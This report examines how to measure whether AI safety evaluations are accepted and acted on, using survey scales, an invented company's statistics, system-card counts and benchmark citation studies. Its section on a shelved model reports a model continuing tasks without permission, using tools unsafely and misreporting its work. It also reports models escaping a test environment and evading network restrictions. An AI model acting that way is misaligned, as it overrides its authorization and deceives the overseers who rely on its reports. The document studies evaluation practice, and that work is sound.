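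The Usage Rating Profile-Assessment, a version for assessments, is the closest of these questionnaires to what a safety team needs. *Initial validation of the usage rating profile assessment for use within German-language schools* (Briesch, Casale and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of a German translation with 101 teachers. The statements grouped somewhat differently than in the English original, but the researchers thought a shorter version could still measure several aspects of usability reliably.

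| Questionnaire | When it suits |
|---|---|
| AIM, IAM and FIM | A quick comparison of teams, or of one team over time |
| Treatment Evaluation Inventory | Judging whether a treatment is acceptable, especially to parents or staff |
| Intervention Rating Profile | Judging a proposed intervention, especially in a school |
| Usage Rating Profile-Assessment | A longer study of why people use or avoid an assessment |

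For the invented company, the AIM, IAM and FIM are the best place to start because they are short and need little rewording. If the scores are low and interviews suggest that managers or missing support are the cause, the Usage Rating Profile-Assessment could provide ideas for further questions.

### Using the scales with AI developers

None of these questionnaires appears to have been validated with AI developers. The evidence comes from counsellors, clinicians, teachers and others in health and education. Engineers may take "implementable" to mean that someone can code the test, rather than that a team can fit it into its working week. Like the ASA questionnaire for clinicians, the 12 statements also leave out the fear of being judged by the result.

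The company can't validate the scales properly with 16 engineers. *Translation, Cross-Cultural Adaptation to Malay, and psychometric evaluation of the AIM-IAM-FIM questionnaire* used 170 people to explore how the statements grouped together and another 235 to evaluate the scales. Recruiting that many developers through social media risks collecting unusable responses. Viglione and colleagues, who advertised their survey there and offered a chance to win a gift card, had to discard 116 of 198 responses, mostly because the written answers were unintelligible.

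A small pretest is more realistic. *Danish translation and cultural adaptation of three implementation outcomes of healthcare innovations* checked that people found the statements clear and relevant before planning larger statistical tests. The company could ask a few engineers to explain each statement in their own words, then rewrite any that they interpret differently.

The company could also use stories, as Weiner and colleagues did. Half the engineers would read about a test that fits their product perfectly but takes two weeks to run, and the other half about one that takes five minutes but has nothing to do with their users. The first group should give higher IAM scores and the second higher FIM scores. If both groups give similar scores on both scales, the company shouldn't rely on the scales to distinguish a test that fits poorly from one that is impractical to run.

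### Scoring an invented survey

Suppose that eight product engineers and eight training engineers at the invented company fill in the IAM. The product engineers give the 400-conversation test an average of 2.4, and the training engineers give it 4.2. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary around the average, is 0.8 in each group. The 95% confidence interval for each average is:

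mean ± t × s / √n = mean ± 2.365 × 0.8 / √8 = mean ± 0.67

Here *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of people. The multiplier *t* is 2.365 rather than the usual 1.96 because eight answers give only a rough estimate of how much people's answers vary. The interval runs from 1.73 to 3.07 for the product engineers and from 3.53 to 4.87 for the training engineers. The difference between the averages is 1.8, with an interval of about 0.9 to 2.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

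These intervals assume that each group of eight is a random sample from a larger group. If the company has only eight training engineers and all of them answered, 4.2 is simply their average, and the interval is at best a rough guide to what similar engineers might say. If the eight product engineers volunteered out of 60, the interval doesn't account for the possibility that people with complaints were more eager to answer.

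The average for all 16 engineers is 3.3, which lies outside both groups' intervals and hides that one group thinks the test fits and the other mostly doesn't. Some researchers would still call it favourable because it is above 3. The average also depends on how many engineers from each group answer. If 24 training engineers had replied with the same average of 4.2, the overall average would have been 3.75, even though the product engineers thought no better of the test.

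The training engineers may be thinking of the underlying model, which the test suits reasonably well, while the product engineers are thinking of their own users. More computing time or simpler instructions wouldn't resolve that difference. The safety staff should ask the product engineers which conversations seem wrong for their products, and should look at each product separately. The spreadsheet helper's engineers may object to the whole test, while the companion app's engineers may object only to how the teenagers talk.

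The hospital assistant's team might need a different remedy. Suppose its engineers rate the test 4.5 for appropriateness but only 1.9 for feasibility. Rewriting the scripts would then waste effort, and the safety staff should find out what is stopping the team. Scores on the separate FIM statements may help. Averages of 1.4 for "possible" and 2.7 for "easy to use" would suggest an outright obstacle rather than awkward software. But the staff would still have to ask the team to learn that the obstacle is its contracts.

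## Measuring use inside a company

Engineers can approve of a test but never use it, like the invented company's hospital team, whose contracts rule it out. To measure use, a company has to look at what people did, and much of the evidence is already in its logs, tickets, messages and minutes.

### How well opinions predict use

Researchers who study workplace software have compared opinions with use for decades. Many rely on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 and which Venkatesh and colleagues later developed into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). In Davis's model, people who find a system useful and easy to use intend to use it, and this intention leads them to use it. But much of the evidence doesn't measure actual use. In *Technology acceptance*, Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007) found that researchers had concentrated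 on how intention affects self-reported use, and questioned that focus.

Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, reviewed 79 studies that measured actual use through users' own reports or objective sources such as computer logs. Intention to use a technology was likely to be correlated with actual use. Perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, the two opinions central to the model, were less likely to be. The review counted how many studies found each link, so it is better evidence that a link exists than of its strength.

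The acceptance questionnaires measure approval of a test, which is closer to finding it useful than to intending to run it. A company that wants to predict use should probably add to them a statement about a specific action, such as "I will read the result before our next release decision."

The company should then check the answer against a record. When people report both their opinion and their use, as in the hospital and school studies of the acceptance scales, they may adjust one to match the other, which makes opinions seem to predict use better than they do. Some studies of software combine intention and use in a single scale, so they can't show whether one predicts the other.

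Yousafzai and colleagues also asked whether the model works equally well when use is mandatory. If the invented company's release software ran the test automatically on every version, people's opinions of the test couldn't predict how often it ran, but they might still predict who reads the results.

With six teams, the company can't learn much by correlating ratings with logs, because the correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to differ reliably from zero. It would learn more by interviewing the teams whose ratings and behaviour don't match, such as one that likes the test but never opens the results, or one that dislikes the scripts but reads every result because it has no other information about distressed users.

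Logs can also miscount how many people have read a result. An engineer may open the results page and close it two seconds later, while a colleague may read the score in a message and never open the page. An easy way to check is to ask a few people a week later, without warning, what the result was.

### Five outcomes to record

Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility come from a list of eight outcomes that Enola Proctor and colleagues published in 2011 for studying how organizations take up new practices. Weiner and colleagues explain that Proctor's group thought these three matter most while people are deciding whether to adopt a practice. A company can measure the other five (adoption, penetration, fidelity, cost and sustainability) largely from records.

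The table adapts Proctor's definitions to a safety evaluation. Its figures are invented and cover 20 release candidates, meaning versions of an assistant that a team proposes to release.

| Outcome | Meaning | Formula | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Teams decide to start using the test | Teams that decided to use it ÷ teams expected to use it | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% |
| Penetration | The test becomes part of ordinary releases | Candidates tested ÷ eligible candidates | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
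| Fidelity | Teams run the test as its designers intended | Runs that followed every required step ÷ all runs | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% |
| Cost | The money and time needed to introduce and run the test | Total cost ÷ results that arrived before the decision | $13,000 ÷ 10 = $1,300 |
| Sustainability | Teams keep using the test after the initial push | Adopting teams still using it after a year ÷ all adopting teams | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |

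To measure adoption, the company needs a dated record of who decided to use the test. The date the safety staff switched it on for everyone doesn't count, because the teams may not have decided to use it.

Penetration depends on which candidates count as eligible. The company should define eligibility in advance, or a team could declare its product exempt after a bad result. It should also calculate penetration for each team. If all four untested candidates came from the hospital team, the overall figure of 80% would hide the fact that five teams were at 100% and one was at zero. Reminding every team to run the test would then be pointless.

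To measure fidelity, the safety staff can check that each run used all 400 conversations, the current scoring rule and the assistant's own standing instructions, and that the team did not repeat the run more often than the rules allow. If three teams used an old version of the scripts and a fourth left out its assistant's standing instructions, those four runs would still count towards penetration, but their scores might not apply to the product that users will get.

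The total cost in the table is $3,000 to set up the test plus $625 for each of the 16 runs, mostly for engineers' time. That averages about $813 per run, but the cost per result that could inform a decision is higher because six results arrived too late. If the test delays a launch, the company should add the cost of the delay.

Sustainability is worth measuring only after any special help has ended, because use may then decline, as it did after the clinicians' training course. In the invented company, one team might stop running the test when the engineer who looked after it leaves.

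A test result, unlike a treatment, helps nobody until someone acts on it, so a company could do well on all five outcomes and still ignore every score.

### Three ways to use a result

Researchers who evaluate public programmes faced this problem in the 1970s, when officials commissioned studies of schools and welfare schemes and then seemed to ignore them. In 1977 the sociologist Carol Weiss argued that research often changes how officials understand a problem, so people who looked only for decisions that followed directly from a study would miss much of its influence. A 1981 review by Laura Leviton and Edward Hughes distinguished instrumental, conceptual and persuasive use. Persuasive use overlaps with what other researchers call symbolic use.

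Instrumental use means the result changes a decision. The company can test for it by comparing what the decision-maker intended before seeing the result with what they did afterwards. If the release committee planned to launch the companion app on Monday, saw 11 unsafe replies and postponed the launch, that looks like instrumental use.

Conceptual use means that the result changes what people understand, whether or not it changes their decisions. People readily say they learned something, so asking for predictions is a better test. Before a run, the companion app's engineers could write down how many conversations they expect the assistant to fail and why. Suppose they expect two failures, both caused by slang, and the result is 11, mostly in long conversations. A few months later, the safety staff can ask them for a prediction about a new version. If the engineers now expect trouble in long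 conversations, the earlier result probably taught them something.

Chou and colleagues make a similar distinction between learning and launching in product experiments. They think an experiment has learning value if it changes a relevant belief or informs a later action, and they report that Netflix runs some experiments that won't lead to a launch whatever the result. A safety test that never delays a release could therefore be worth running if it changes how engineers build the next version.

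Symbolic use means that people cite a test result to justify a decision they have already made. To detect this, the company can check whether the decision was made before the decision-maker first saw the result. It can also check whether people cite good and bad results equally often. If product managers mention every pass in their launch announcements but never a failure, they are probably using the test mainly for show. Symbolic use isn't necessarily dishonest, since a committee with good reasons to launch may cite a pass that supports them, but the citation isn't evidence that the test influenced the committee.

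A company can use a single result for several purposes. It might delay an assistant's release because of a bad score, learn why the assistant failed, and later advertise the delay as proof of its caution.

### Twenty release candidates

Suppose the invented company's committee finally agrees on a limit, so that more than four unsafe replies in 400 counts as an alarm. The safety staff then follow the next 20 release candidates, with these invented results:

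| Stage | Candidates | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed for release | 20 | |
| Test run | 16 | 80% |
| Result finished before the decision | 10 | 63% |
| Result read | 8 | 80% |
| Result discussed | 5 | 63% |
| Change followed | 2 | 40% |

It would be easy to conclude that the company acts on the test only 10% of the time, because a change followed in 2 of 20 cases. But only four of the ten timely results crossed the alarm threshold. The other six were passes, after which releasing the assistant unchanged was a reasonable response. Both changes followed alarms, so the calculation should be:

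Rate of action = timely alarms followed by a change ÷ all timely alarms = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

With only four alarms, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%, so the company can't yet tell whether it acts on most alarms.

The 50% figure also leaves out the ten candidates that had no timely result. Six of them had a late result, so the staff can count how many of those six crossed the limit. If all ten crossed it as often as the candidates with timely results did, about 8 of the 20 candidates needed attention and only 2 of those 8, or 25%, got it. The company should report both figures, because the first measures how people respond to a timely alarm and the second measures how well the whole process protects users.

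Six test results came too late for the decision, making lateness the most common reason the company didn't use a result. Faster scoring might therefore help more than persuading the committee to take the test seriously.

The staff should also find out what happened to the two alarms that led to no change. They may be the two timely results that nobody read, in which case nobody chose to ignore them. Or the committee may have discussed both and released the assistants anyway, perhaps for a good reason, such as finding that the scoring rule had marked several safe replies as unsafe. A committee that looks into an alarm and rejects it has still used the result, so the release record needs a space for the reason.

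Changes that follow a pass belong in a separate count. A team whose assistant gives three unsafe replies, which is under the limit, may still fix them. Adding such cases to the numerator could push the rate of action above 100%.

### Did the result cause the change?

A change that follows an alarm might have happened anyway. The team may have been planning it for weeks, or users may have complained about the same problem on the same day.

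The easiest way to find out whether a test changed a decision is to record the intended decision before anyone sees the result. The committee's chair might write "release, 90% sure", open the score and then write down the new decision. Suppose the chair had intended to release one of the two assistants that were later changed, but had already decided to delay the other because of complaints. The test changed the first decision and supported the second. The chair should look at the score before any other new evidence, or it won't be clear which evidence changed the decision.

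Chou and colleagues recommend that records of experiments explain how the findings informed later decisions. They also recommend recording inconclusive and abandoned ideas, because otherwise a company may preserve mostly its successes and most memorable failures. Similarly, if the safety staff write up only the alarms that led to a change, the test will appear to work every time.

Recording intentions misses important fixes made before a test. A team that knows the test is coming may fix its assistant, pass and launch on schedule. The test has then made the product safer, but the chair's intention hasn't changed.

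A company can also commit in advance to what it will do at each score. Suppose its rule is to delay any assistant with five or more unsafe replies, and the committee delays one with seven. The test is an obvious explanation, but the committee might have delayed an assistant that bad without the rule. Comparing assistants just on either side of the limit gives better evidence. Those with four and five unsafe replies are about equally safe, so if the committee releases nearly all of those with four and delays nearly all of those with five, the score is almost certainly responsible. This comparison needs far more than 20 candidates. It is also unreliable if teams rerun the test until they pass, which could produce a suspicious number of scores of exactly four.

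Public commitments by AI companies are rarely this exact. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the risk policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say.

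Stelling and colleagues recommend pairs of thresholds, so that if a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of safeguards must reach another. For example, if an assistant gives more than four unsafe replies, the system that passes conversations to a helpline might have to catch at least 95% of a separate set of dangerous conversations. The researchers scored companies' written policies rather than their actions, so a company with a vague policy may have exact limits that it keeps private. Even then, outsiders couldn't check whether the company had followed them.

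The third method is to introduce the test to teams on different dates, in random order. If the companion team starts in January and the spreadsheet team in March, the staff can compare them in February, when only the companion team has the test. A company-wide event, such as a newspaper story about chatbots and suicide, should affect both teams, not just the one with the test. Unlike a record of intentions, this comparison can detect fixes that a team makes before the test runs.

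With six teams, the evidence will be limited. If three teams chosen at random start in January and the others start in July, there are 20 ways to choose the first three. Even if every early team made more safety changes than any later team, this would happen by chance one time in 20. Starting one team at a time allows 720 orders, so the evidence could be stronger, but it takes longer.

The company also needs an outcome it can measure the same way for every team, such as the number of safety changes before each release. It could run the test on all six assistants and withhold the scores from teams that haven't started, but then the safety staff might know about dangerous advice and not report it. They should agree beforehand to report any severe failure immediately, even though this weakens the comparison.

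Staggered dates can't isolate every effect. All six assistants run on the same underlying model, so if the first team's results lead the training engineers to fix that model, the other five assistants improve immediately too. The method works better for changes that a product team makes to its own assistant.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on September 28. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about its work.

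Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Journal's report, says that during testing the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or hadn't done. It had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse and keep refining the underlying model.

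This looks like instrumental use, because the company changed its release plan after getting poor results. The investigation could also lead to conceptual use. One of Hardy's interviewees had never seen a benchmark decide a launch, but that happened here, at least if "benchmark" includes a company's private tests.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 seems less likely to have been purely symbolic because it was bad for business. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects sceptics to call it a publicity stunt, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson still objects to a private company making such a decision, because outsiders have to take its word about what happens next.

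None of these reports names a test, a score or a limit. Jain mentioned two broad problems, which OpenAI could have found with one evaluation or dozens. *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* (Tom's Guide, 2025) quotes the company's general position that its published safety evaluations were "one part of our decision-making" about deployment.

The standard may have changed as well as the scores. Over the summer, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached the company Hugging Face. OpenAI later wrote that its response included strengthening its alignment training and thresholds, so a model with the same results might have passed earlier in the year. On September 20, about a week before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, a different OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training. That incident could have made managers more cautious about a borderline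 result, though no report confirms that it did.

OpenAI described its approach more fully in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that the company uses a "safety case" process, which requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and slows releases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. It normally combines several kinds of evidence, which makes it harder to attribute the outcome to any one test.

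The next Astra release makes the decision harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem may have been milder this time, GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed mainly because it exceeded its authorization, or OpenAI may have weighed the same fault differently in November.

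OpenAI cancelled only the public release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally, where many of the recent incidents had occurred. To show what any single evaluation contributed, OpenAI would have to publish the limit it had set, the model's score and the decision it was planning before it saw the score.

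## Measuring uptake from public evidence

A company can check its own logs and minutes to see how its teams use a test, but regulators, customers and the people who built the test usually can't. They have to rely on public evidence, mostly counts of citations in research papers, downloads, mentions in the model cards or system cards that developers publish about their models, and stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can bookmark a project by starring it.

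| Count | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Researchers referred to the benchmark in a paper | Private use by companies, and whether the researchers ran the benchmark |
| GitHub stars | People bookmarked the code | Whether they ran it, and why they wanted it |
| Downloads | People or programs fetched a copy | How often anyone used that copy |
| Mentions in cards | A developer chose to report the test | Unpublished tests, and whether the result mattered |

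Stars are hard to interpret because people can star the same code for different reasons. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* describes a public collection of 940 successful attacks on AI models, with the harmful replies, that accompanies the safety benchmark JailbreakBench. The collection had 68 stars, some of which may have come from people who wanted to use the attacks. Download counts can understate or overstate use, since a company may download a dataset once and run it for years, while an automated script may download it again every night.

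More popular models don't necessarily have better safety documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a model's card contained. Counting terms is a crude method, because a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" counts as much as a test result.

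Even finding mentions of a test is difficult. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the model documents they examined, including 52 for evaluation. A search for a single heading would miss many of the tests.

### Which safety benchmarks researchers cite

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* examines whether people choose safety benchmarks with good code. The study looked for every benchmark released between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 1 November 2024 on three subjects. These were jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), prompt injection (planted text that misleads a model about its task) and hallucination (false statements that sound correct). The study found 31 benchmarks and compared them with 382 other papers on the same subjects.

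Two doctoral researchers then independently tried to run each benchmark's example code by following its instructions. They gave up on any code that still didn't work after four hours. If their results differed, the study used the better one. All this took more than 220 hours.

Of the 31 benchmarks, 12 (39%) ran without modification, nine ran after repairs and three never ran. The other seven had no public code. The study's statement that 61% of repositories need modification is too high because it counts those seven. Half of the 24 with code ran as published. Only five benchmarks (16% of the 31) had flawless installation guides. The most common faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that didn't exist.

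Repairs can make a benchmark's scores hard to compare. Some of the code failed because OpenAI had changed the software library that programs use to reach its models. One tester rewrote the outdated commands, while the other altered the library or added code to make the old commands work. Two papers that cite the same benchmark may therefore report results from slightly different tests.

Because nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks people run, the researchers relied mainly on citation density:

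Citation density = citations by other authors ÷ days since the paper's release

Dividing citations by a paper's age in days makes it fairer to compare older papers with newer ones. The benchmarks averaged 0.095 citations a day, or about 35 a year.

Benchmarks with ready-to-run code had a higher citation density than those without accessible code (p = 0.005), but at most seven benchmarks were in the group without code, which is a very small comparison group. Benchmarks whose code needed repairs didn't differ reliably from either group.

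Author prominence, measured by the highest h-index among a paper's authors, had a clearer link with citations. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The highest h-index had a correlation of 0.71 with citation density but no reliable correlation with code quality. Well-known authors may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may design better benchmarks, and the study can't separate these explanations.

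Coding standards, measured by programs that check code for errors and complexity, did not reliably correlate with citations. However, only 27 benchmarks had public repositories, so the study could have missed a modest preference for well-written code. With that sample, a correlation would have to reach about 0.38 to be distinguishable from chance, and higher after the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons.

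The researchers also surveyed 42 people with experience in the safety of language models. Twenty said that better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it makes no difference. These answers seem to conflict with the citation data, but respondents may have understood "code quality" to mean that the code works, which would be consistent with what researchers cite. Thirty-six said they expected, at minimum, code that runs after some debugging.

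Thirty-two of the respondents said they typically spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository is usable. The study's testers needed about two hours on average to get an example running, so many respondents might have given up on a benchmark that works.

Citations are evidence of use by researchers, who list their sources in papers. An engineer who runs a benchmark before a launch has no paper to cite it in, and the company may prefer to keep the score private. Even among researchers, a citation can mean that someone criticized the benchmark or mentioned it as background, so a benchmark with 500 citations might never have affected a product. The invented company's test of 400 conversations is unpublished and would have no citations even if it delayed every launch. This is partly why developers of widely cited benchmarks may not know whether any company uses their work.

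### What developers report at release

Release documents are better evidence of what developers do, because the developers write them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that accompanied new models and 248 later sources, such as papers and public rankings. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources. The researchers scored how fully each source reported on seven dimensions of social impact:

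- 0: no evaluation reported
- 1: a vague mention, such as "Our model can exhibit X"
- 2: a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context

For environmental and financial costs, the study adapted the scale to cover information such as the hardware used. The table gives the share of release reports that left out each dimension and the average score by year, calculated from the study's quarterly figures.

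| Dimension | Left out | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
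| Financial costs | 54% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Labour of data workers and content moderators | 92% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| All seven | 67% | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

These data show a decline, but its cause is hard to determine. Only 17 of the models came out in 2022, compared with 74 in 2024, so newcomers that report little could have lowered the average on their own. But some established companies also cut back. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The decline also wasn't steady, as the overall average rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third.

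The study mainly compares developers' own reporting, which averaged 0.77, with outsiders' evaluations, which averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference in detail because a release report gets a zero for every dimension it omits, whereas an outside study is scored only on the dimensions it examined. When release reports did cover a dimension, they averaged about 1.7. Outsiders still gave more detail, but much of the gap comes from what developers left out.

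Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they depend on its developer for other information, such as how many people labelled the training data and how much they were paid. The study found no outside evaluations of data-labelling work.

The ten interviews with developers help explain the omissions. Companies gave social impact low priority unless it helped product adoption or a rule required it. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Others described practical obstacles. For example, emissions depend on where a data centre gets its power, and some computing providers won't reveal even its zip code.

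These accounts describe two different decisions that both lead to a score of zero. A company that sees no business reason to run a test has no result to publish, while a company that fears embarrassment may have a result and withhold it.

The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the test was, so a thorough account of a poor test could get a 3. Reuel and colleagues left out subjects such as biological weapons, on which some developers report far more. Anthropic's release reports averaged only 0.51 for social impact, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk for one Anthropic model, Claude 4 Opus, and none for DeepSeek R1.

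### Safety evaluations in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers two versions of one model that have different safeguards. The card names ten specific safety tests in its summary and contents list, and identifies many others only by subject, such as child safety. The table sorts some of these tests, along with evaluations from OpenAI and Google, by origin and by link to a decision. For Anthropic's tests, the last column is based on the card's summary.

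| Evaluation | Developer | Origin | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym (hacking ability) | Anthropic and OpenAI | Shared by rival companies | Indirect: both companies restricted hacking because of the model's overall ability |
| Influence campaigns run by AI agents | Anthropic | Internal | None: Anthropic called the result inconclusive |
| METR's tests of AI research ability | Anthropic | Outside evaluator | Indirect: consistent with a "low" risk rating |
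| Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | Anthropic | Outside the company | None stated |
| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) | Anthropic | Academic | None stated |
| Simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | OpenAI | Internal | Unclear: OpenAI added monitoring but gave general reasons |
| Frontier Safety Framework evaluations | Google | Internal, with some outside advice | By policy: dangerous capability levels call for safeguards |

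None of these entries shows that one score decided a launch. Where they do link results to a decision, developers usually drew a general judgement from several results and chose a safeguard based on that judgement. For example, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", but attributed this to recent incidents rather than a test score.

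A company can set a threshold for a test and still discount a result that crosses it. In the influence campaign test, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic discounted the result because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Both objections are reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have raised them if the score had been reassuring.

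The order of publication doesn't show whether OpenAI's test results influenced its restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, and that OpenAI rated its hacking ability "critical" and blocked some uses. OpenAI had announced before the launch that it would limit access to the most advanced hacking features and publish test results later, but it may already have had the scores when it made that decision.

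OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes the simulation of coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its system card, OpenAI says it decided to monitor the model's tool use after release to observe its behaviour and add a layer of protection. Those reasons would apply whether the simulation had gone well or badly.

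Google's model cards can't be compared directly with Anthropic's system cards, because Google DeepMind publishes its full results in separate safety reports and only summarizes them in the cards (*Frontier safety*). The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is spread over a card, a safety report and a methods supplement (*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*). Anthropic puts most of its results in one document of more than 200 pages. Counting only the cards would therefore show fewer tests at Google, even if both companies had run the same number. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the policy in the table's last row, but the existence of a policy isn't evidence that a particular result triggered it.

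A test's origin can also be unclear, because the people who design a test often don't run it. Academics created BBQ, but a company can run it and report the score without involving them. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the September card internally. The company says outside testers also contributed to its launch decisions, though it doesn't specify in its general description which results mattered.

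Developers may also credit outside contributors only after a card is published. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic added a note about the contribution of CAIS, an outside organization, to a virology test. Someone who classified the tests on the first day might have counted that one as internal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also says that cards may change as the company updates its evaluations. Anyone counting tests should save a dated copy of each card.

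### What a mention or an omission can prove

A published score doesn't show that any decision depended on it. Suppose the invented company tested 16 of its 20 release candidates and published a score for each one it tested. An outsider would see 80% coverage and might conclude that the test was influential, even though a change followed in only two cases.

The score may also apply to a different version of the product. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers a model that can run as one agent or as several working together, but its results are for a single agent unless xAI states otherwise. Single-agent results don't show how the multi-agent version would perform.

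Outsiders often can't check a reported score against a second one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel et al.) compiled 101,955 results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Several organizations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of them. Developers were less often the only source for safety benchmarks than for general ones, which is encouraging. But 96.5% of all measurements lacked at least one basic detail that an outsider would need to repeat them.

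An omission doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release, but a week later there was still no card (Fortune, 2025). Google eventually published a six-page card, which one governance expert called "meager" (Fortune, 2025). If the spokesperson was right, the missing card did not mean that tests were missing, but until Google published the results, outsiders had only the company's statement as evidence.

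A developer may also rely partly on tests of an earlier model. Anthropic based part of its risk assessment for Claude Opus 5 on the new model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed (*System Card*, July 2026).

Omissions still count as evidence, and how much depends on how often the developer publishes its results. Let *t* be the chance, before anyone reads the card, that the company ran a particular test, and *p* the chance that it would report the result if it had. If the card doesn't mention the test, the chance that the company ran it becomes:

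t × (1 − p) / (1 − t × p)

Suppose *t*, the chance that a company ran the test, is 60%. If the company reports 95% of its results, an omission lowers that chance to about 7%, so it probably didn't run the test. If it reports only 10%, the chance falls to about 57%, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the omission. Unless a law requires disclosure, companies may be less willing to report bad results than good ones. In that case, an omission also makes it more likely that any result the company has is bad.

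Counts based on release documents also miss tests that stop a release, because a model that a company never releases normally has no system card. For example, alignment tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but a count of the tests in published cards would leave them out.

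## Telling a flawed evaluation from an unwelcome one

When a product team rejects a safety test, the test may be flawed, or the team may just dislike the result. Ratings and usage logs can't distinguish the two, because an engineer who has found a broken scoring rule and one who wants to launch on Monday could both give the test 2 out of 5 and stop opening the results.

### Can developers judge their own tests?

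The main objection to using social validity in AI safety is that developers have an interest in lenient tests. Parents who rate a treatment for their child usually want it to work, but an effective safety test can delay a product team's launch. A company that keeps revising its tests until the teams like them may end up with tests that every assistant passes. On this view, a test that developers reject is more likely to be sound than one they approve of.

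The argument depends on three premises: that developers gain when their system passes, that this interest affects their opinion of the test, and that they therefore tend to approve of bad tests and reject good ones.

Developers usually gain from passing, but not always. The invented company's training engineers need failed conversations to improve the model, so a test that finds none is useless to them. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can even benefit from frightening results about a model's capabilities, because they imply that the model is powerful.

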